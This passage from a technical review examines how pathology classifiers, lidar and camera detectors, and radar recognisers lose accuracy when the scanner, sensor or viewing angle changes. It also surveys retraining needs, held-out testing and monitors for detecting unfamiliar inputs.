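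Thiringer and colleagues trained classifiers on public American slides to predict tumour grade and the results of routine laboratory tests, then applied them to the five sets of Stockholm scans. AUC stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but calibration shifted, so the same predicted probability corresponded to different actual frequencies on different scanners.

How both can be true follows from the way a classifier uses features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that scanner and stain seem to be linearly encoded in the features of one widely used model, H-Optimus-0. In the simplest case, a new scanner adds the same list of numbers, d, to the features h of every slide. A classifier with weights w and constant b then computes

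w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

so every patient's score moves by the same amount, w·d. The order of the patients doesn't change, and neither does AUC, which depends only on order. But if the shift is 0.8, a patient whose score was −0.4 now has 0.4, and the predicted probability of disease rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A clinic that treats everyone above 0.5 would treat this patient on one scanner and not on the other. Real shifts won't be this uniform, particularly since most slide classifiers give some patches more weight than others.

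This may also explain part of the contrast with Aubreville's result. F1 depends on a threshold, so it falls when scores shift, even if their order stays the same. But the tasks, networks and training data also differed, and finding single cells is probably more sensitive to blur and colour than judging a whole slide.

Carloni and colleagues at the medical AI company Lunit measured how much predictions for the same specimen vary between scanners. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines and predicted from each scan whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. For each test specimen, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by their mean. This ratio averaged between 0.32 and 0.45 for the five foundation models. Scanning at half the magnification on one of the machines gave ratios of only 0.12 to 0.17, so changing the scanner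 affected these models more than reducing the resolution did.

It is hard to tell from the ratio how patients would be affected. The same spread of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.1 when the mean score is 2, and a ratio of 2 when the mean is 0.1. Carloni and colleagues don't report how many specimens would have received a different answer on a different machine. They point out that some brands dominate in certain regions, such as Hamamatsu in Asia, so a model that performs poorly with one brand could lead to worse care across a whole region.

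The measurements also show why plotting the features isn't enough to judge a scanner's effect. In two-dimensional plots, slides processed by the model UNI didn't appear to cluster by scanner, unlike those processed by the other four models. Yet UNI's ratio was 0.40, in the middle of the group.

Much of the signature seems to be unnecessary for the medical task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tuned seven foundation models on slides that combine 13 staining recipes with seven scanners. The training rewarded a model for giving the same spot of tissue similar features under different conditions. Before this training, the models picked the matching spot on another scanner's image from 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time. Afterwards, they did so at least 99% of the time, on scanners and stains that the training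 had partly left out. Matching across stains was harder, partly because different stains require neighbouring slices of tissue that don't contain exactly the same cells. Accuracy on that task rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

The seven models' robustness indices rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, and their average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks also improved. The index gains somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. The matching test also reused tissue from the training slides. On a separate set of benchmarks, calibration got worse for several models, so better agreement between scanners didn't guarantee probabilities reliable enough for clinical use.

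## Cars with a different lidar or camera position

Two cars rarely record the same traffic from the same spot. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), which introduces a collection of converted lidar scans, describes the lack of a common dataset for controlled comparisons as a major limitation of the field. Researchers therefore often train a recogniser on one car's data and test it on another's, which changes the streets and the traffic as well as the sensor. In a 2020 test of this kind, accuracy fell sharply, largely because American cars are bigger than German ones.

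### How a lidar samples a pedestrian

If a lidar's laser pulse comes back after t seconds, it hit something ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. This distance and the pulse's direction give one point in space. A typical roof lidar spins a column of beams set at fixed vertical angles, so each beam sweeps a ring around the car. The recogniser, called a 3D detector, must find the objects in the resulting cloud of points and draw a box around each one.

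How many beams hit a pedestrian depends on the angle between neighbouring beams. Suppose a 64-beam and a 32-beam lidar both sit 1.8 m above the road and spread their beams evenly over a vertical field of view of 28°, from 24° below the horizontal to 4° above it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, give these limits for the 64-beam lidar used for KITTI, a dataset from the area around Karlsruhe. The even spacing, and the same limits for the 32-beam lidar, are simplifying assumptions. Neighbouring beams are then 28°/63 = 0.44° apart with 64 beams and 28°/31 = 0.90° apart with 32. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at distance R covers a vertical angle of

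arctan(1.8/R) − arctan(0.1/R)

which is 4.9° at 20 m and 1.9° at 50 m.

The number of points also depends on how often each beam fires. According to *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), KITTI's lidar records up to 115,000 points in a tenth of a second. If it completes one turn in that time, each beam produces about 1,800 points, or one every 0.2°. With the same rate for both lidars, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide gets roughly these numbers:

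| Distance | 64-beam lidar | 32-beam lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11 beams, 78 points | 5 beams, 38 points |
| 50 m | 4 beams, 13 points | 2 beams, 6 points |

Six points in two rows could come from either a pedestrian or a post. A detector trained on the 64-beam lidar would have seen patterns this sparse only from more distant pedestrians.

The number of beams can also overstate the level of detail. The Argoverse dataset was recorded with 64 beams, but they came from two stacked 32-beam lidars. Wang and colleagues point out that the beams lie very close together in pairs, so the second beam in each pair adds little detail.

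Lowering the 64-beam lidar from 1.8 m to 1 m changes the pattern again. Its highest beam now hits a pedestrian 5 m away at a height of 1.35 m, so no points land on the head. The beam that points 2° downwards reaches the road after 29 m instead of 52 m. If the detector receives heights measured from the lidar, every object appears 0.8 m higher.

### Detectors moved from Germany to the USA

Wang and colleagues trained two detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. KITTI was recorded in Germany and nuScenes in Boston and Singapore. Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo came from American cities. nuScenes used a single 32-beam lidar, while Waymo combined five lidars and recorded about ten times as many points per car.

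The measure was average precision (AP), a score out of 100. A detector gives each box a confidence, and raising the confidence threshold removes false boxes but makes the detector miss more cars. AP summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A box counted as correct only if the volume it shared with the true box was more than 70% of the total volume the two covered.

These are the results for one detector, PointRCNN, on unobstructed cars within 30 m:

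| Training and test data | Trained on the test dataset | Moved unchanged | Given true car sizes | Retrained on resized cars | Retrained on 10 labelled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 85.3 | 11.9 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 70.9 |
| KITTI to Argoverse | 57.8 | 27.7 | 65.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 38.1 | 13.3 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 82.5 | 13.1 | 78.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 |
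| Argoverse to KITTI | 82.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 82.5 | 13.4 | 63.9 | 35.6 | 58.7 |

The drop from 85.3 to 11.9 with a new lidar came from badly drawn boxes rather than missed cars. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the overlap needed for a correct box to below 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained there.

The main error was in the size of the boxes. Suppose a car is 5.0 m long, 1.9 m wide and 1.8 m high, and the detector places a box of 4.2 × 1.7 × 1.5 m entirely inside it. The overlap is 10.7/17.1, or 0.63, so the car counts as missed. A lidar sees a car from one side only, so the detector has to guess the hidden dimensions from the cars in its training data. The same points on a rear bumper may belong to a 4 m hatchback in Karlsruhe and a 5 m pickup in Phoenix. The correct label for a given input has therefore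 changed as well, which makes this more than covariate shift.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave each roughly located box its true size but kept its position and direction. This recovered 65 of the 73 points lost between KITTI and Waymo (89%), but only 52% of the loss from Argoverse to KITTI and 44% from Lyft to KITTI. These percentages are somewhat too high, because detectors trained on the test dataset also get sizes wrong and weren't given the same correction. From KITTI to Argoverse, the correction even raised the score above that of the detector trained on Argoverse.

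The average car size in a country is easy to find, but the true size of every car is not available in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore resized the training cars and their points by the difference between the average sizes in two datasets, then retrained the detector on the altered scenes. This needed no labelled scenes from the new country, and it raised AP by 41.4 points for a detector transferred from KITTI to Waymo. Adding the difference to the predicted boxes instead worked much worse (16.2), apparently because the detector had already enlarged its boxes a little for the bigger cars, so the full correction overshot.

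The lidar still mattered. A detector trained on nuScenes did better on two other datasets than on its own. For cars up to 70 m away, it scored 40.7 on nuScenes, 71.4 on Lyft and 68.2 on Waymo when only the outlines of the boxes from above were compared. A detector trained on sparse points can evidently use dense ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. On nuScenes, the detector's score fell from 73.2 within 30 m to 17.1 between 30 and 50 m, about what one would expect from the small number of beams at those distances.

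### Cameras that move or tilt

A camera doesn't measure distance, so a network has to infer it from the picture. One cue is how far below the horizon an object meets the road. From a camera 1.5 m high, a point on the road 20 m away lies 4.3° below the horizon. If the camera tilts down by 2°, the point moves up in the picture, and a network that still assumes the old tilt would place it 37 m away.

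*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tested this on MonoDepth, a network that estimates distances from one photograph, by cropping photographs at different heights to imitate camera tilts of up to 2 or 3 degrees. MonoDepth corrected for only part of the tilt, with a regression coefficient of 0.71 where full correction would give 1. With 71% of the tilt corrected, the spot in the example would appear to be 23 m away.

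Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation*, studied networks that turn a car's camera images into an overhead map of the surrounding objects. They first used a driving simulator, where they could move the camera and change nothing else, to compare a network trained at the original camera position with networks trained at each of 36 new positions. Accuracy dropped sharply even for small changes in tilt or direction. Changing the height did little harm to one of the two designs they tested, Lift-Splat-Shoot, which sums features vertically.

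For the second experiment they trained the other design, Cross View Transformers, on 30,000 real images and tested it on realistic simulated ones. This network receives the camera's position along with the image. The scores below use the same kind of overlap measure, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Change to the camera | Given the new position | Given the old position | Trained with synthesised views |
|---|---|---|---|
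| None | 0.170 | 0.170 | – |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
| Depth 1.5 m | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| Height 0.2 m | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| Height 0.8 m | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

When the camera was raised by 0.8 m, the network failed because its position input was unlike any in training. The network could still use the image from the higher camera. It found almost nothing when given the correct new position (first column), but its score returned to 0.170 when it was given the old, now incorrect one (second column). For tilts of −10° and +5°, the unfamiliar image also greatly reduced accuracy, since more than half was still missing with the old position.

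To make the synthesised views, a second network estimated the distance of everything in a real image, built a surface from those distances and redrew the scene from the new camera position. The map network then trained on a mixture of real and redrawn images, which restored accuracy to about the original level for every change. The average gain of 14.7% given in the abstract is in percentage points of overlap, since the six scores in the first column average 0.030 and those in the last average 0.177. Keeping the old position input would have given an average of 0.133 without retraining, so it would have achieved about 70% of that gain.

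The scores in the last column are also slightly inflated, because Klinghoffer and colleagues tried three mixtures for each camera position and reported the best test score. The starting point of 0.170 is low, partly because the network was trained on real images and tested on simulated ones. Still, the redrawn views clearly helped with tilt, where the easier fix left most of the problem unsolved.

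This gain probably came from matching the new viewpoint, because adding synthesised images helps much less when the camera position stays the same. In *Geo-EVS* (2026), adding 40 generated views to a car's five real ones improved a camera-based detector by only about one point. *MV2* (2026) compares several newer redrawing methods and reports that their images get steadily worse as the new viewpoint moves away from the real cameras, with switching to a different vehicle among the hardest cases.

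Other designs can also fail even when given the correct camera position. *BEVHeight++* (2023) describes a test in which small random camera tilts reduced the scores of existing detectors that rely on estimated depth to under 15%, even on the easiest vehicles, although the detectors received the updated position.

### How much retraining a new lidar needs

How much Cummings's objection about retraining for each new sensor matters depends on how much new data the retraining takes.

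The cleanest recent evidence comes from *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, in which Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), of the Japanese company TIER IV, moved a detector from a robotaxi to a self-driving bus. The taxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller ones around the body. The bus had lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a roof unit on such a tall vehicle leaves large blind spots. The two vehicles' datasets came from the same region and used the same labelling rules. The score was mean AP (mAP), averaged over five object classes. It counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, so the box-size problem that dominated Wang and colleagues' results hardly affects it.

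| Training data | mAP on the bus | AP for buses | AP for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi only | 53.1 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Taxi, then 10% of the bus data | 61.8 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Taxi, then all the bus data | 64.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Taxi, then bus data with machine-made labels | 52.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

The whole bus dataset has about 13,000 frames, so a tenth of its training set is at most 1,300. Those frames produced three-quarters of the improvement that all the data did. The resulting detector nearly matched one trained from scratch on all the bus data, which scored 62.0.

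Moving from the taxi to the bus vehicle did not lower AP for pedestrians and lowered it by less than three points for cars. Buses accounted for nearly 80% of the gain from the first 10% of data. The new lidar layout may not fully explain this. Adding the bus vehicle's data to the taxi's training set also raised AP for buses on the taxi's own test, from 49.7 to 66.4, which suggests that the taxi data had too few useful examples of buses. As with the German cars, the objects themselves may account for part of what looks like a sensor problem.

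Hand-labelling a thousand frames is still slow, because someone has to fit a box to every object. In the TIER IV experiment, labels from a larger, slower model made the detector slightly worse, mainly on pedestrians and bicycles. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with automatic labels. The team tested four detectors trained on nuScenes on data from a bicycle in Munich, whose lidars sit lower than a car's. Some of the detectors mistook poles and bushes for pedestrians, because poles and bushes look more like standing people from that height.

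The researchers then retrained the detectors on 941 machine-labelled frames, about eight minutes of riding. The four scores rose from 48.4–63.5 to 71.8–77.2, with the biggest improvements for pedestrians and cyclists. The machine-made labels scored only 63.9, lower than all four retrained scores. Detectors can outperform the labels they were trained on if the labels' mistakes are irregular enough that training averages them out.

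It isn't clear why machine labels worked in Munich and failed in Japan. The Munich labels combined the output of several detectors trained on three car datasets, and a tracking program checked them for consistency from frame to frame, whereas TIER IV relied on one model. The Munich test is also small, with 86 frames from three short sequences. A person made its reference boxes by correcting machine labels, which may favour detectors trained on similar labels. This bias is unlikely to explain gains of 14 to 23 points, because the uncorrected labels scored so poorly.

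Some researchers try to avoid retraining altogether. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which one track tested whether detectors could handle new lidar positions without retraining. That track's winning entry, *GBlobs* (2025), is based on the observation that most detectors receive the absolute coordinates of each point and use them as a shortcut. If every pedestrian's head in the training data is 0.1 m below the lidar, height alone is a good clue, but it fails when the lidar is mounted lower. GBlobs instead describes the local shape formed by neighbouring points, which stays the same when all of them shift by 0.8 m. It is weaker at long range, where points often have too few neighbours to form a shape, as with the six points on a pedestrian at 50 m.

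Another option is to convert the data, without retraining the network. *Cyclops* (2026) includes a step that rearranges scans from other lidars to resemble those from the lidar its network was trained on. But that network turns sparse scans into dense images, so its success is little evidence that conversion would work for detecting pedestrians.

This evidence supports Cummings's claim that a new lidar usually calls for retraining, but the retraining now takes only a modest amount of data. A detector that already works on one vehicle can recover most of its accuracy with roughly a thousand frames, which sometimes don't need to be labelled by hand. Even in 2020, detectors trained on Lyft and Waymo data and then fine-tuned on 20 labelled KITTI scenes matched one trained from scratch on 500.

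Testing still takes hand-labelled data from the new sensor. Finkbeiner and colleagues needed their 86 checked frames to find out that the machine labels had worked. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), which builds a roadside lidar detector from simulated data, used several hundred labelled real frames to choose between versions. Showing that a car is safe would take far more, because dangerous failures are rare. The experiments also used lidar alone, while Cummings was writing about the algorithms that combine a car's sensors. Even after a lidar detector has adapted to its new position, its output may still conflict with the cameras' output in ways that are new to those algorithms.

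## Detecting that a recogniser is outside its training conditions

Engineers rarely have hand-checked labels, like those that Finkbeiner and colleagues made, for the images a recogniser processes in use. They therefore have to monitor the images, the recogniser's outputs or the sensor's settings to infer when conditions have changed. Before putting the recogniser into use, they can also test it on conditions deliberately left out of its training to measure how much a particular change reduces its accuracy.

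### Tests that hold out a whole condition

Engineers can split a collection by viewing angle and hold out each angle in turn, training on the others. This also works for sensors (training on four scanners and testing on the fifth) and for range (training on images from within 300 m and testing on more distant ones).

The radar experiment by Shaya contains a complete rotation of this kind, because four of its 14 training sets lacked just one depression angle:

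| Angle held out | Accuracy at the three training angles | Accuracy at the held-out angle |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| 30° | 72.8% | 68.1% |
| 45° | 71.0% | 66.6% |
| 60° | 77.4% | 36.7% |

The loss is less than 5 points when the held-out angle is 30° or 45°, each of which lies between two training angles, but about 41 points when it is 60°, which lies beyond the steepest training angle. An engineer who held out only 30° or 45° might wrongly conclude that a new angle hardly matters.

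The deployed version would normally be trained on all four angles, so the engineer wants to predict its accuracy at a fifth. For 75°, the last row is the closest guide because it also involves a view steeper than any in training. For 37°, the middle rows are better, though probably too pessimistic, because 37° is only 7° or 8° from the training angles on either side and the collection's smallest gap is 15°. The average of the four held-out results, 56%, is a poor guide to accuracy at either angle.

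The held-out figures cover only four angles, so they are a sample of four for judging how the recogniser will do at new angles in general. Each figure looks precise because it comes from about 7,000 images, but more images at the same angles would not enlarge that sample.

Engineers can also spoil such a test without noticing. If they try ten versions and keep the one with the best held-out score, they are in effect training on the held-out condition. Shaya avoided this by using only images from the training angles to decide when to stop training, and by using each test set once. The test also needs conditions that vary separately. If one camera took all the steep images, holding them out also removes that camera from the training data.

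### What the National Academies advised the Air Force

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that models in use are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. It lists the resulting drop in performance among the major risks of AI and recommends that the US Air Force develop standard test protocols to measure the effect of each risk.

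Much of the committee's advice concerns models already in service. The Air Force has traditionally finished testing an aircraft's design before testing whether crews can carry out missions with it. The committee considered this division unsuitable for AI because engineers keep retraining the models. It wanted aircraft to record what their sensors captured and how the models behaved, so that engineers could notice a deviation, retrain the model and test it under both the old and the new conditions. Commercial monitoring tools are often designed for a constant, fast data connection, which most Air Force operations lack, so some retraining and testing may have to happen in the field.

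The committee's main example was Project Maven. According to the National Academies, the Maven team tested each model on images that the vendors had never seen, rather than relying on the vendors' own results. In 2019 or 2020, a new version of one model scored worse than its predecessor. Users needed the update immediately, but the team held it back and eventually found that the vendor had lost several data scientists and hadn't tested the new version properly. This assessment came partly from an insider, since one committee member, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, had earlier used Maven's lessons to set up a Pentagon testing directorate.

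The episode is good evidence that independent tests can catch a bad update. It is weaker evidence that they can catch failures caused by a change of view, because images withheld from a vendor may still come from the same angles and sensors as its training images. The Air Force's target-recognition program could have passed a test on withheld oblique images and still failed on overhead ones.

The committee also found that the Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI. A different office has since issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development.

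### Low confidence

The simplest monitor flags every image on which the recogniser's confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.7. It adds almost no computation, since the recogniser already calculates its confidence. But it works only if wrong answers still mostly have lower confidence than right ones in the new conditions. In the Air Force's test, where confidence may have exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points, this monitor would probably have missed most of the errors.

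Before use, engineers can check for overconfidence with the expected calibration error (ECE). *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a paper on language models, follows Guo and colleagues in dividing the confidence scale into ten bins of equal width. If bin b contains n_b of the N answers, with average confidence c_b and a fraction a_b correct, then

ECE = (n₁/N)·|a₁ − c₁| + … + (n₁₀/N)·|a₁₀ − c₁₀|

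A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make confidence a useful warning of mistakes. A recogniser that assigns confidence 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but engineers can't use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculating ECE also requires correct labels, so engineers can't use it to monitor performance on unlabelled images.

Recalibrating on old data doesn't make confidence reliable at a new viewing angle. Suppose a recogniser chooses between two vehicles, and the winning score is always 4 points ahead, which softmax converts to a confidence of 0.98. On held-out images from familiar angles, it is right only 88% of the time. Temperature scaling divides the scores by 2, so the lead becomes 2 and the confidence 0.88, which matches the accuracy. At a steeper angle, the unscaled lead is still 4 points, but the recogniser is right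 only 55% of the time. Its scaled confidence is still 0.88, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.33. Dividing by 20 instead of 2 would make confidence match accuracy at this angle, but engineers would need labelled images from the new angle to find that number.

Recalibration also would not help the monitor choose which images to flag. With two classes, dividing all the scores by the same number keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so the monitor could have flagged the same images before recalibration by using a different threshold.

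Detectors can also miss objects altogether. A missed object has no box in the output, so there is no low confidence score to notice. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector trained on one collection of driving images and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. In another study it covers, recalibration improved detectors' confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made their boxes less accurate. Both studies set their confidence thresholds on data from the training distribution, so those thresholds can't guarantee any particular miss rate after a shift.

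### Distance from the training data

Softmax doesn't measure how familiar an image is. A distance-based monitor does, by measuring how far the image's features are from those of the training images. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way features vary together. If h is the list of features for an image, μ is the average over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix (which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair), the distance is

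D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Engineers usually calculate a separate average for each class and take the smallest distance.

Suppose one feature responds to a lorry's wheels and another to its side windows. Over the training images of lorries, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Views that show the wheels well usually show the windows well too, so the features have a correlation of 0.8. The formula becomes

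D² = (h₁² + h₂² − 1.6·h₁h₂) / 0.36

An image with the features (1.5, 1.5) has a distance of 1.6, while an image with (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 4.7, although both are a straight-line distance of 2.1 from the average. The second distance is larger because a lorry with a strong wheel feature normally has a strong window feature too. If the training features follow a normal distribution, about 29% of familiar images have a distance above 1.6, and only about one in 77,000 has a distance above 4.7. A threshold of 2.45 would flag the second image, but it would also flag 5% of familiar images.

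This monitor fails when a new view gives an object features close to those of another class. Suppose the average for buses is (5, 5), with the same covariance, and a lorry seen from above has features (5.2, 4.9). Its distance from the bus average is 0.5, so the recogniser labels it a bus and the monitor raises no alarm. This could easily happen in practice, because training favours features that separate the known classes in familiar views and does not reward the network for keeping features that would reveal an unfamiliar angle.

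The opposite failure is a false alarm, in which a large distance correctly indicates a new scanner but the scanner does no harm. In the simplified scanner example above, the added list of numbers, d, can make the distance very large without changing any answer if w·d is zero. Real scanners seem to come close to this in some tasks, since Thiringer and colleagues found markedly different features but largely the same AUC.

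Lohn mentions the Mahalanobis distance as one way to measure how unfamiliar an input is, but suspects that certifiers may find rough, qualitative grades more useful.

### Checking the recorded conditions

Engineers often don't have to infer the angle or the sensor from the image, because they have a record of both. For class c, whose training images have depression angles a₁ to aₙ, the angle gap of a new image taken at angle a is

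g_c(a) = the smallest of |a − a₁|, …, |a − aₙ|

A simple monitor flags an image if this gap exceeds a threshold, the range lies outside the recorded limits, or the sensor isn't on the list. In the Air Force's test, both the angle and the sensor were new, so such a check could have flagged every near-vertical image before the program processed it.

The record of training conditions has to list combinations of conditions. If camera A took all its training images at 20° and camera B took all of its at 70°, the training set includes both cameras and both angles, but not camera A at 70°. Four angles, three range bands and two sensors give 24 combinations, and many collections will have images for only a few.

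A monitor also has to cover each class separately. Shaya proposes calculating the gap for every candidate class and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. How well this works depends on which classes count as candidates, as his experiment with a partly filled library shows. When the missing vehicles' nearest training images were 45° away, the networks labelled 89.5% of the missing vehicles' test images as vehicles that the library did cover at the test angle. The gap for the covered vehicles was zero, so a monitor that checked only the chosen class would pass all of these wrong answers. It would flag the other 10.5%, most of which the networks had labelled correctly.

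Checking every class in the library would flag all the images of the missing vehicles, but also every image of the covered vehicles at that angle, and the networks classified 68.6% of those correctly. Checking only the few highest-scoring classes might be a reasonable compromise, but Shaya doesn't report how often the true vehicle was among them.

A check of this kind can't detect changes that nobody records, such as snow, camouflage or a different background. It would not have warned of the steep loss in new scenes in the same radar collection. Some collections don't even record the viewing angle. Xia and colleagues had to estimate it from the drone videos, and a neural network's estimate may become less reliable in the same unfamiliar conditions that affect the recogniser.

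### Estimating accuracy without labels

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images doesn't estimate how many of the recogniser's answers are wrong. Average thresholded confidence attempts this for a whole batch of unlabelled images. The method comes from *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance*, one of several papers on the subject that *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) cites. Engineers first take labelled images from familiar conditions and choose a threshold t so that the share of images with confidence above t equals the recogniser's accuracy on them. For the new batch, they then calculate

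estimated accuracy = number of images with confidence above t / number of images

A recogniser's accuracy under new conditions can be estimated from its confidence scores, using a threshold set on familiar images. If the recogniser gets 800 of 1,000 familiar images right, the threshold is the level that 800 of its confidences exceed, say 0.65. If only 550 of 1,000 images from a new angle exceed 0.65, the estimated accuracy for that angle is 55%. The confidences don't have to be calibrated, but they do have to fall as accuracy falls. If a new angle halves the accuracy to 40% but leaves the confidences unchanged, the estimate stays at 80%.

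A better formula can't remove this weakness entirely. A recogniser can produce the same confidences on two batches even though it is mostly right on one and mostly wrong on the other, and any accuracy estimate based only on those confidences will be the same for both.

Other methods use agreement between recognisers. When two of them give different labels to an image, at most one can be right. If they agree on a fraction A of the images, their average accuracy can therefore be at most

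A + (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2

If two recognisers agree on only half the images, their average accuracy is at most 75%, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both can give the same wrong answer on every image.

Agreement between models can still reveal errors that one model's confidence doesn't. *FORUM* (2026) tested models that find the object a phrase describes in a picture, and measured one model's confidence by how consistent its answers were over eight attempts. When that model was confident, it was right 85.0% of the time if the other models agreed with it, but only 33.3% of the time if they disagreed. The test didn't involve a new angle or sensor. Agreement may be less informative in those conditions because models trained on similar pictures can make the same mistakes, as the image networks did with the stretcher.

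*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method that trains extra classifiers to disagree with the original on a new batch of images while still agreeing with it on familiar ones. If this is hard to do, the familiar images probably determine the answers on the new batch. If it is easy, the familiar images leave those answers open, as happens with underspecification, and the shift may be harmful. Detectron can work with fewer than 100 images, which suits a sensor that has just entered service.

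A person can also serve as the second recogniser. According to the National Academies, some self-driving car systems save data from moments when the AI and the driver disagree. This helps engineers find useful training examples, but it works only while someone is still driving or watching closely.

### New classes and new views

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs focuses mainly on semantic shift, in which objects from new classes appear. A change of sensor is normally a covariate shift, so most of this research addresses a different problem.

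Any label a vehicle recogniser gives a horse is wrong, so rejecting the image is always correct. But a lorry seen from above has a correct label, which the recogniser may still give. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 steep views right. A monitor that flags all 100 detects the new angle perfectly but also rejects 70 correct answers. A more useful monitor would flag only the 30 errors.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a plot of two features, in which examples from the known classes move closer to the boundary between them. The correct boundary does not move, but a trained recogniser only approximates it, so it is likely to misclassify more examples. A new class, by contrast, can appear anywhere in the plot, including far from every boundary.

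Benchmarks differ on whether a monitor should flag a covariate shift. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a "full-spectrum" test that treats shifted images of known classes as familiar, so flagging them counts as an error. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors need to flag such images because networks can be unreliable on them. Flagging the same image can therefore raise or lower a detector's score, depending on the test.

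*An Information-Theoretic Framework* describes its test as the first comprehensive comparison of standard detectors on covariate shifts. The detectors' settings had been tuned to spot new classes, which may put some of them at a disadvantage. The paper's own method gained most on deliberately misleading images and computer-generated ones, but neither result shows how well it would detect a steeper viewing angle. In the full-spectrum test, ASH-S did best among the methods that adjust a network's internal values to improve detection. On corrupted images, these adjustments barely changed average classification accuracy, so they didn't repair the recogniser's errors.

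Research on autonomous driving comes somewhat closer to the changes a recogniser meets in use. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the features of general foundation models to detect both new objects and changes in light or weather. A separate model might detect a new viewing angle that the recogniser's own features don't show. However, its features may also change when the recogniser is unaffected, which would cause false alarms.

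Better test images for a change of camera may come from ImageNet-SES, a 2026 study cited by *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). It simulates changes in the sensor and surroundings, and anchors the simulation in real recaptured photographs. Engineers can already build a suitable test for viewing angle from any collection with a held-out angle. They would score a monitor by how well it separates the recogniser's right answers from its wrong ones at that angle, and compare it with flagging everything.

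### When there is no safe fallback

Lohn argues that detecting unfamiliar conditions has limited value when a system has no safe way to stop. Even with a perfect detector, a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger and has to swerve or carry on. A military system that has lost its communications can't ask anyone for help, and some cyber defences may act too fast for a person to intervene.

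He also partly answers this objection. A system that can't stop may still be able to rely less on the affected part. A car, for example, could give its lidar or radar more weight when its camera images look unfamiliar. How safe this is depends on how often it happens and on whether the sensors fail independently.

Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a lidar misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100,000 cases. When a monitor flags the camera and the car relies on the lidar alone, the miss rate rises to one in 100. If this happens 0.1% of the time, the overall miss rate is about one in 50,000, but at 10% of the time it is about one in 1,000, and the lidar becomes the main limit on safety. The calculation also assumes that the lidar still works normally. Moving the sensors to a taller vehicle could make the data from both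 unfamiliar at once.

Held-out tests can help determine when a system should switch. Shaya's network, trained only at 45°, was wrong on 10.8% of images at that angle, 28.1% at 30° and 58.4% at 60°. If an aircraft spent 60% of its time at 45°, 30% at 30° and 10% at 60°, the overall error rate would be about 21%. If all the 60° images went to an analyst, the network's error rate on the rest would be about 17%. Most of the remaining errors would come from images at 30°, which might not seem worth flagging because they are only 15° from the training angle.

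Passing images to a person works best when that person has time to look. In the experiment on unusual poses, people with no time limit took about two seconds per object. An analyst studying a radar image usually has two seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in that time, and a driver who wasn't watching the road would need longer.

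## Reducing the loss

After a system flags a steep view, getting a correct label still requires engineers to improve the recogniser, change the image before the recogniser processes it, or pass the case to another sensor or a person. Some of these remedies need labelled images from the new conditions, while others need only unlabelled footage or extra computing time.

One way to judge a remedy is by the share of the loss it recovers:

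share recovered = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy in familiar conditions − accuracy before)

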